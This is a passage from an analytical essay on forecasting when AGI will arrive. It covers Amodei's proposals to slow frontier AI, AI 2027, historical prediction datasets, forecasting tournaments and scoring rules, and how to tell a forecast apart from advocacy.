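Trump rejected the slowdown. Alberto reports that the Chinese side responded that Amodei was following a "Cold War playbook", and that the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, accused him of trying to preserve American dominance. Neither reply, as Alberto relays it, disputes how fast AI is advancing. Amodei shares part of Trump's reasoning. He insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he wants to keep advanced chips from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Trump and Amodei disagree about whether the United States can accept the risks of slowing down, and a forecast of when AGI will arrive wouldn't settle that disagreement.

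Infobae's main criticism was that Anthropic had committed only to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Any slowdown depended on competitors, on an exemption from antitrust law, and eventually on agreements with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own. On 30 November, less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading, Amodei announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic used the time mainly to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve future ones. Amodei returned to the subject after the share sale, which counts slightly against the marketing theory,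 though the founders still own a great deal of stock.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. It also proposes that any federal law serve mainly as a minimum, which would leave states free to go further in most areas. This second proposal fits poorly with the theory in *AGI Hype*, because a company trying to escape rules about present harms would want federal law to override state law.

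Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", a position that critics on the other side find far too timid. Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow to 50. Häggström revises the offer to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). If six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of ability, as he supposes, the waiting periods add up to only 12 weeks.

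In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay its forecast dates. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the takeoff, the median delay would be about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Waits of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests writing into law, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this last figure is slightly too low.

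Lifland wants long delays, so early AGI dates help his case. But he and Amodei disagree less about when AGI will come than about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks another year or two would help greatly, and the United States might be able to delay that long without losing its lead. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. No American lead is that long, so he wants an agreement with China. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to believe careful management and moderate caution are enough, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Estimates of how long safety will take can serve a speaker's interests just as well as estimates of when AGI will arrive, so they need the same scrutiny.

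### AI 2027 as a forecast and a warning

Lifland's group has made both forecasts and policy proposals. When it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, it said its goal was predictive accuracy and that it hoped to start a broad conversation about where AI was heading. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows. The group said that the slower ending wasn't a recommendation and that it would make recommendations later, which it has since done. Lifland now calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time for negotiating an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it.

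The year in the title has a fairly innocent explanation. A story has to follow one course of events, and the most likely year is a natural choice. But a title has no room for probabilities, and "2027" sounds more urgent than the authors' later median dates.

Even specialists have mistaken the title of *AI 2027* for its forecast. Sarma and colleagues write that Kokotajlo moved his date from around 2027 to around 2030, although his median was already 2028 when the story appeared. They see the move as a healthy sign that forecasters respond to evidence. In *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, internetofbugs takes the same kind of revision as proof that no evidence could count against the group, which can always "move the timeline and insist that they're still correct". That isn't quite fair, because the group publishes its probabilities and has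 also moved its dates earlier when the measurements pointed that way. But internetofbugs has a point about the title, because if 2027 passes without AGI, the group can accurately say that it never thought AGI by then was more likely than not.

*AI 2027* warned about the danger of racing to build AI, but readers in power didn't necessarily draw that lesson. Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI if it became dangerous, Vance worried that China wouldn't pause too and the United States would fall behind.

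### When a forecast changes the outcome

A forecast of AGI can affect when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore was at first describing a trend, but chip companies came to treat it as a schedule because each expected its competitors to keep up and knew it would fall behind if it didn't. In the 1990s, the American chip industry's association built its technology plans around it. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

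Moore's law was accurate, but its success is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because an entire industry spent heavily to make it come true. The same caution would apply if AI companies adopted METR's trend as a target and then met it. Predicting a race can also help cause one, even if neither side wanted it at first. If American officials expect China to race for AGI, they have a reason to race themselves, and Chinese officials who see this have a reason to do the same.

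A warning can make the disaster it predicts less likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if governments ignore a warning and a 20% chance if they act on it, and that they are equally likely to do either. The overall forecast is 40%. If governments act and no disaster happens, the result doesn't show whether the 60% was right. A forecaster who had wildly exaggerated that figure could point to the same result and claim that the warning prevented the disaster.

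The best protection is to publish the two conditional probabilities separately, before anyone knows what governments will do. Later readers can then score the forecast whose condition came about and leave the other unjudged. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for a related reason, since officials need to know how their choices would change the odds. Some warnings also include a claim that people can check whichever condition comes about. Amodei predicts what AI agents will be able to do within a year and fears what they will do. If companies improve their safeguards, the disaster may never happen, but evaluators can still test in a closed environment whether agents have the ability he predicted.

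Forecasters can also misuse this excuse. Anyone whose date passes without AGI can say that the warning worked, so it matters how much the response could have delayed AGI. Lifland estimates that a six-week training delay and a 14-day waiting period account for a few weeks at most, so they couldn't explain AGI arriving three years later than the AI Futures Project expects. By publishing those estimates in advance, he has made the excuse harder for his own group to use. The long pause he wants could explain a late arrival, because the group's dates assume that nobody slows AI down.

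## How past predictions turned out, by who made them

If interests distort forecasts, company heads and safety campaigners should name dates that are too early, and opponents of regulation should name dates that are too late. People with nothing at stake should miss about equally often in each direction. Past predictions can test this only partly, because AGI hasn't arrived by any agreed definition, and so a prediction of AGI itself can so far only have failed by being too early.

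### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined predictions of when AI would match human abilities. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the middle answer when several experts had replied. If somebody had predicted only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. He also had to interpret ambiguous phrases such as "within thirty years", which could be an estimate or an outer limit.

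The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, but many were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34%) fell in that range, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). A popular explanation is that predicting AI in about twenty years makes the predictor's work sound important, while nobody can check the prediction until the predictor's career is over. Armstrong and Sotala treated the cluster as weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

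They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. The law did badly. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected year of death.

Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and these had similar time horizons to the ones still open. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else and that newer predictions might well share the faults of the old ones. They had expected experts to do badly because people learn to judge well from quick feedback, which nobody who predicts AGI gets. But their comparison measured how far ahead people's predictions were, not how accurate they were.

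### A misread spreadsheet column

The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Another column recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and 62 of its entries were "expert authority", the same as the number of experts Armstrong and Sotala had reported. The label apparently covered experts who gave no reasons beyond their own judgement, along with non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who used a model or an argument were therefore counted as non-experts. Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and three other people were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made the error.

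Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who had made them:

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

He warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", but the groups do look different. After the correction, all of them except the "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, while the claim that experts are indistinguishable from everyone else no longer held. The old conclusion may still appear in later work, such as the paper Armstrong announced in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* before Grace found the mistake.

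Grace's group also cleaned up the data in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, survey results that had been counted as one person's prediction, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI. It also added a few missing predictions, bringing the total to 65. The median predicted date stayed at 2030. Age had almost no correlation with how soon people expected AI (r = −0.017), which is further evidence against the Maes-Garreau law.

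Predictions made before 2000 put AI about as far in the future as those made later. The six made before 1980 were more optimistic, since all of them put AI less than the whole set's median of 30 years away. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* describes a larger survey from the 1970s. Most of the computer scientists who answered it did not expect human-level AI by 2014, so the early enthusiasts whom people still quote were unusual even then.

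### Optimists in the field and in the record

Public statements generally seem to skew toward early dates. When AI Impacts compared them with surveys of similar people, the survey dates were roughly a decade later, although individual comparisons ranged from 2 years earlier to 23 years later. People who volunteer a prediction are more likely to have something exciting to say or a strong agenda.

Early dates are also easier to find. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of this century. Only those who expect it before 2050 have a reason to mention it. Someone who searched the books for predictions would find only early ones, even if none of the writers had tried to persuade anybody.

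People who enter the AI field may already be optimists about it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* tries to estimate how much this affects predictions. In the MIRI data since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for the six people outside both AI and futurism. AI Impacts treats the gaps between these groups as rough upper limits on the effect of selection bias, because some outsiders may be too pessimistic and some insiders may know more.

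Opinion has since moved towards the insiders' predictions. AI researchers' most recent estimate for HLMI is 2042, and Metaculus's for its harder AGI question is 2032. The group that AI Impacts suspected of the most bias no longer looks unusual. Even if optimists are more likely to enter the field, their predictions could still be right. The definitions differ, and nobody yet knows who is right.

### Forecasts whose outcomes are known

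Shorter-range forecasts offer a better test because many of them can now be checked. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts had given them 24.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

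Superforecasters were more accurate than climate experts on the climate questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and climate experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. In both fields the specialists predicted faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. This is consistent with specialists tending to be optimistic about their own technology, whether or not it does well. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

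A survey by the newsletter AI Digest comes closer to testing the safety campaigners' forecasts. Its 421 forecasters were mostly junior people in AI. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. If such worries inflate forecasts, this survey should show the effect.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were too high on a software repair test (88% against 80.9%) and too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.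 People who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate.

### Todd's comparison

In October, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had overestimated it slightly. Todd also forecasts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, so he could include his own numbers. The table combines his figures with two from the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of hard programming problems.

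| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Median expert: 14%; Todd: 23% | Already 33% or 53%, depending on the source |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
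| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The sources disagree about AI's score on LiveCodeBench Pro. Todd writes that it reached 53% by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports 33%, which GPT-5.2 scored after the institute's survey closed that December, and treats this as the minimum for the question's final answer. One reader commented that the hard set had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five. On a set that size, 53% would be eight, so the two scores may differ by only three problems. The figures may also come from different models, or from different sets, since the site changes its problems over time. By either figure, the median expert, who didn't expect 33% until 2030, predicted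 much slower progress than occurred. But on a 15-problem set, each problem changes the score by almost seven points, so the scores are a poor measure of how far off that prediction was.

"Almost everyone" is also too strong for FrontierMath. In August 2025, Todd forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026. AI Digest's readers had already predicted 40% by the end of 2025, which turned out to be right. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between that trend and the older one.

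Todd has a stake in the verdict because he argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company heads' hype. Finding that the hype was nearly right vindicates him. But he also publishes his misses, including a median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue by the end of 2026, which may turn out to be too optimistic. He also points out that he and most other forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment by now.

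Todd suggests that anyone who had read company leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well. How reassuring this is depends on how the error grows with the length of the forecast. If things take up to a year longer than leaders say, "AGI in three years" means three to four years, but if they take up to three times as long, it means three to nine. Todd's rule fits both possibilities because it covers only short forecasts.

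His comparison supports only part of what critics of company heads expected. The leaders tended to err in the direction of their interests. But superforecasters, who have no evident interest in late dates, were further off in the other direction, so a lack of commercial interest did not make people accurate about AI.

### One right out of five

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression. The website grades what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". By early September it had settled five of its 11 predictions and found only one correct, that an AI would win an IMO gold medal by 2025. The four incorrect predictions came from Amodei, Musk and Altman, who ran AI companies at the time, and Geoffrey Hinton, who then worked for Google.

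Selecting predictions that attracted attention explains much of the result. Suppose a hundred people predict when something will happen, half too early and half too late, and journalists quote the ten with the earliest dates. All ten will be too early, even though the group as a whole had no bias. Todd mostly used questions that the Forecasting Research Institute had put to a whole panel, so he didn't select people for making extreme predictions.

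The two lists also cover different kinds of predictions. Most of Todd's questions concern benchmarks and revenue. The ledger's one successful prediction is similar, since it concerns a contest with a fixed score for gold, but its four failed predictions are about AI doing people's jobs or being smarter than everyone. The verdicts on both lists are consistent with AI having improved at tests faster than most people expected and taken over work more slowly than its promoters promised.

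Pass-or-fail grading adds to the contrast, because a prediction that comes true three months late counts the same as one that never does. It also ignores probabilities. The ledger credits the IMO prediction to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime campaigner on AI risk, who had bet on it against the researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky had given it at least a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. Yudkowsky deserves credit for the higher number, but he hadn't said it would happen.

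Only five claims have been settled, so changing one verdict would double the success rate or cut it to zero. The AI Forecast Ledger's list of claims also changes; it had 12 in August.

### What the executives and promoters said

The wording of these predictions often leaves room for more than one verdict.

**Hinton on radiologists.** In 2016 Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and hospitals are still short of them. Following his advice would have made the shortage worse. But the AI Forecast Ledger graded him on the number of radiologists, and his prediction was about who would do the job better. Testing it would require studies comparing AI's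 readings of scans with doctors'.

**Musk on AI smarter than any person.** In 2024 Musk said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Jessica Taylor (jessicata), who wrote *The AI Timelines Scam*, grades dated predictions every year. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she marked this one mostly false, though she found it hard to judge because AI is far better at some things than others. In 2025 Musk pushed the date back by up to a year and sounded more certain, predicting an AI smarter than any human at anything either that year or "next year for sure".

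**Amodei on code.** In March 2025 Amodei said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". jessicata judged this false in any sense that matters. She thought AI wrote less than 90% of the code that big technology companies put into use, and that counting every line anywhere would be pointless, since a simple script can produce any number of lines. A reader thought Amodei might have meant lines of code, and suspected the true share was quite high. Amodei had been talking about jobs, which suggests he meant useful code. In June 2026, nine months after his deadline, he claimed only that AI wrote most of the code at major AI companies.

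Other predictions missed by more. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and later said that AGI was more likely than not in 2026. A popular AI commentator predicted that the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. That December, AI could do 2.5% of a range of online work tasks, according to the Remote Labor Index, which Marcus cites. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI and one of those who warn about AI, expected AI to be capable in 2025 of causing billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths. Taylor marked this "likely false", but the absence of a disaster doesn't prove that no AI could have caused one.

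At least one bold prediction from inside a company did better. Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic predicted that by mid-2026 models would work alone for full eight-hour days. METR's 50% time horizon passed eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February. By that measure he was right, but METR warns against reading its time horizons as time spent working unattended.

Taylor found that most predictions about 2025 overestimated AI. She adds that people who expect striking progress are more likely to make striking short-term predictions. This selection effect is also the main problem with the ledger's list.

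### Where the sceptics went wrong

The forecasts that erred furthest on the late side were about mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the solution, and Todd says doing so could take years. He had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted it. Marcus had called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

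Optimists also missed on this question. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. If the proof holds, McLau's forecast was less than a year too early, while the surveyed researchers' median was 28 years too late. Pass-or-fail scoring would count McLau's forecast as wrong and leave the researchers' forecast unscored until 2054.

Taylor judged one of her own sceptical predictions wrong. In 2023 she wrote down a word puzzle and predicted that in 2025 AI would probably still fail on something similar that people found easy. She admitted that she had underestimated language models, especially those that reason step by step.

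Marcus has also been right. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single AI would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Brundage, and jessicata graded this correct. One reader thought a leading model could probably manage another of the tasks, writing a bug-free program of more than 10,000 lines, but one more task wouldn't have changed the verdict.

Some sceptical claims can't be proved wrong by anything an AI does. The philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room" argument holds that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. Armstrong and Sotala note that even an AI that behaved exactly like a person would not refute some versions of the argument. A claim that AGI will never arrive can be proved wrong only if AGI arrives, so the record of sceptics who avoid dates looks better than it should.

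### AI 2027 graded by its authors

*AI 2027* made many specific predictions about 2025. In February, two of its authors graded them in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They compared each measure's rate of progress with the scenario's and estimated that, overall, the real world was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%. Todd's estimate is 70% to 90%.

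The results differed widely:

- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025. In the story, this happened in June.
- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%. The story had 85%, starting from 72%.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central run of their original model at the story's speed, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on their website, which contained an error.

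The estimate depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions before averaging, which put progress at 58% to 66% of the story's pace. Counting every prediction separately would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The story runs about 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 58% of its pace, it would end in January 2030, and at 84%, in July 2028.

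They preferred the method that made their story look worse, and they published a spreadsheet of the predictions and results for others to check. Still, some of the grades depend on their own opinions. AI's contribution to research speed was graded as behind schedule mainly because they had lowered their estimate of that contribution at the time the story began.

Descriptive predictions leave Lifland and Kokotajlo even more room for judgment when they grade their own work. Their scenario predicted that AI agents in 2025 would work more like employees than like the assistants of the year before. They marked this "fairly accurate", citing the rapid growth of Anthropic's coding agent. Altman made nearly the same prediction, that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and the AI Forecast Ledger marked it as a failure on nearly the same evidence.

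Naam, an outside critic, is harsher. He thinks the AI Futures Project's forecasters have often been "stunningly accurate", but that the scenario greatly overestimates how long a real research task AI can handle. He bases this on OpenAI's figures for its employees' tasks. On benchmark tasks, however, the time horizon was slightly ahead of the model's forecast.

### What the scores can't reach

These grades all cover forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and events a few years away at most. Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasting lacks the resolved forecasts needed to measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events occur. Every predicted date for AGI that has passed was too early, but no one can yet check a forecast of 2029 or 2050.

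It isn't clear that skill at short-term forecasts carries over to long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so listening only to the most accurate forecasters would not have favoured either side. Epoch AI describes how two people could agree about benchmarks and still disagree about AGI. Lifland expects AGI fairly soon, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. An important difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI, so they could both predict next year's scores perfectly and still disagree about when it will arrive.

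Hanania makes a similar distinction in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He grants that people who predicted rapid improvement were clearly right, and that AI has repeatedly done things sceptics said it never would. But he finds this hard to reconcile with how little economic growth or job loss has followed. A company head who was right about the improvement has earned some trust when predicting what the next model will do, but much less when predicting when AI will do most people's work.

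The tournament will produce one result about AGI itself in 2030, when the organisers check whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

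## Tests that separate a forecast from advocacy

Nobody can yet score predicted AGI dates, so readers have to judge a prediction by how the forecaster reached and presented it. There is no agreed procedure for doing so. Sarma and colleagues recommend several useful checks, though they intend them to improve forecasting, not to detect persuasion. Forecasting researchers and critics such as Marcus have contributed others. Two more tests, about revisions and recommendations, follow from the logic of probability and the meaning of advocacy, but nobody seems to have proposed them in this form. A determined persuader can pass any of these tests dishonestly.

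### What the prediction commits the forecaster to

A forecast should name an event and a date clearly enough that it could turn out to be wrong. Forecasting platforms insist on this before they open a question, and Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to be explicit about what they are predicting. "AGI soon" fails this test because no outcome could prove it wrong. A forecaster can pass dishonestly by picking a definition that is precise but very easy to meet, such as a benchmark score that the next model will surely reach, and letting the audience assume the ordinary meaning of "AGI". A sceptic can instead pick a definition so strict that nothing will ever meet it.

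The forecaster should also give probabilities for several dates, as surveys and tournaments often require, not just a single year. The easy way to cheat on this test is to give a very wide spread. Nobody can fault a forecaster for giving every decade some probability, but the forecaster can then talk in interviews only about the earliest tenth of the distribution.

### How the forecaster got there

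One test is whether forecasters publish enough of their data, code and assumptions for other people to rerun the forecast. Sarma and colleagues ask the field to publish more of all three. An advocate can pass this test and still bury a crucial assumption among many minor ones. The volume of material can also mislead readers when nobody intends it to. Lifland has acknowledged that people discussing *AI 2027* sometimes cited the length of its supporting research as a reason to take it seriously.

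The forecaster should also report which inputs affect the forecast most. Sarma and colleagues call for open sensitivity analyses and for outsiders to challenge a model's core assumptions, as happens in climate modelling. Readers can test a model themselves by changing its data and then its assumptions, but few will. A forecaster can look careful while protecting the conclusion by varying only the inputs that barely affect it.

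It also helps to say in advance what evidence would change the forecast. Sarma and colleagues, for example, suggest that government planners revise the assumptions behind late dates if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

Revisions can help separate forecasts from advocacy because honest forecasters shouldn't expect their estimates to rise or fall on average. Someone who expects to raise a probability next month has a reason to raise it today. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance should therefore expect to give it 20%, on average, a year later. If there is a one-in-five chance of news that would raise the estimate to 40%, it should fall to 15% otherwise (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 15% = 20%). The estimate in this example will usually fall slightly, so readers have to consider the size of revisions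 as well as their direction. Still, an estimate that moves the same way for years suggests that the forecaster is ignoring part of the evidence. The AI Futures Project does well on this test because it has moved its dates later and then earlier again. However, an advocate could fake this pattern with a few token reversals.

### Who gains and who agrees

Marcus wants newspapers to print a speaker's conflicts of interest, and Sarma and colleagues want clearer disclosure of funding and institutional ties. An interest doesn't make a prediction false, but readers who know about it can better judge how much to take on trust. Speakers who want to avoid full disclosure usually mention only the smaller interest. For example, an executive can joke about drawing a salary from an AI company without mentioning their shares, and the admission may even win the audience over.

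Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people with nothing to gain, which is why Sarma and colleagues want independent forecasting institutions and Marcus wants reporters to seek outside opinions. But anyone can ask twenty professors and quote only the one who agrees. That professor may also have taken the date from the same chart as everyone else, or may agree only with a weaker claim, such as "AI is improving fast".

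### What exaggeration costs

Marcus complains that predictions cost executives nothing. Forecasting tournaments create a cost by scoring people, often with the Brier score. For one yes-or-no question it is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better.

Suppose a forecaster believes AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 but reports 60%. If AGI arrives, the score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it doesn't, the score is 0.6² = 0.36. Given the forecaster's actual belief, the expected score is 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.30. Reporting 30% would score 0.49 if AGI arrives and 0.09 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Misreporting always adds the square of the gap between the reported and believed probabilities, here 0.3² = 0.09, so forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected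 score by reporting what they believe. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Because the Brier score squares errors, it penalises false certainty about unlikely events only lightly. A sceptic who believes 5% and reports 0.1% raises the expected score only from 0.0475 to 0.0499. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalises this much more heavily. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and the same exaggeration raises its expected value from about 0.20 to 0.35.

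The penalty works only if the forecaster cares more about the score than about the rewards of exaggerating. Suppose a full Brier point costs the forecaster $1,000, and each extra percentage point of confidence brings in $6 in speaking fees and subscriptions. A forecaster who believes 30% but knowingly reports 60% then loses an expected $90 on the score and earns an extra $180. Beyond 60%, each extra point costs more than $6, so 60% is the most profitable number to report. Most people who talk about AGI in public aren't scored, so even a small reward is enough to make exaggerating worthwhile.

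Timing weakens the penalty further. Fortune's *As AI bubble warnings mount, a 23-year-old's $1.5 billion hedge fund shows* (2025) describes belief in AGI as one of the most powerful forces in the AI economy, and investors invest on the strength of that belief years before anyone can check it. By the time a prediction for 2030 fails, the speaker may already have sold the shares, won the grant or left the company.

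### Bets on AGI

A public bet also gives a forecaster something to lose by being wrong. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes one in a footnote to Situational Awareness' *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. The economist Bryan Caplan was known for never having lost a public bet. In January 2023, just after GPT-3.5 got a D on his midterm, he bet Matthew Barnett that AI would still be unable to earn an A on his midterms by 2029. GPT-4 got an A two months later.

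That bet was easy to settle because Caplan already had an exam and could mark it. There is no exam for AGI, so people bet on substitutes. Marcus and Brundage used a list of tasks. A commenter on a sceptical forum post offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines or what they supposedly imply, such as changes in unemployment, economic growth or energy use. Official statistics could settle a bet on those changes, but it would test a different claim, because AGI could exist for some time before unemployment rose.

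Bets are also a poor way to test extreme probabilities. Someone who gives AGI by 2032 a 0.1% chance should be willing to risk $999 to win $1. But $999 in a savings account at 4% would earn about $316 over seven years, so refusing the bet isn't evidence that they doubt their forecast. People who expect AGI to make money worthless have no use for winnings, but they can take the money first. A sceptic pays $100 now, and the believer repays $200 if AGI hasn't arrived by the agreed date. Ignoring interest, a believer who gives AGI a better than even chance by then should accept. But the sceptic has to trust the believer to pay years later.

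Bets on AI are usually trivial compared with the bettors' other interests. For Anthropic's founders, whose shares are worth billions, a $10,000 bet would be a cheap way to look sincere. People also remember bets selectively. Aschenbrenner cites Caplan's bet to support his advice never to bet against deep learning, but a sceptic could just as easily cite a bet that an AI enthusiast lost.

### Keeping the prediction apart from the recommendation

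A reader should be able to accept a forecast and reject the policy that comes with it. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers with identical forecasts may choose differently because their values, constraints and tolerance for risk differ. If doubting a document's policy seems to require doubting its date, its author is probably trying to persuade. Another test is whether the author would give the same date if it helped the other side.

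Readers argued about the distinction between forecasting and advocacy after titotal published a detailed critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. One was disappointed in the forecast but thought it "did end up as good propaganda if nothing else". Another replied that people with real reasons to expect something shouldn't have to exaggerate or mislead anyone to convince them. Forecasters can easily disguise advocacy by publishing the forecast and the policy proposal as separate documents in the same week. Some dates don't need an accompanying proposal to work as advocacy, because the audience will supply one.

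### *Situational Awareness*

In the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He counted orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases, in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Computing power and algorithms were each adding about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a threefold increase. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude in about four years, and he compared the change in the models' abilities to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He expected another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, plus large gains from "unhobbling", which means giving models things like tools and more time to think. He thought a second jump of the same size would produce something like an expert colleague.

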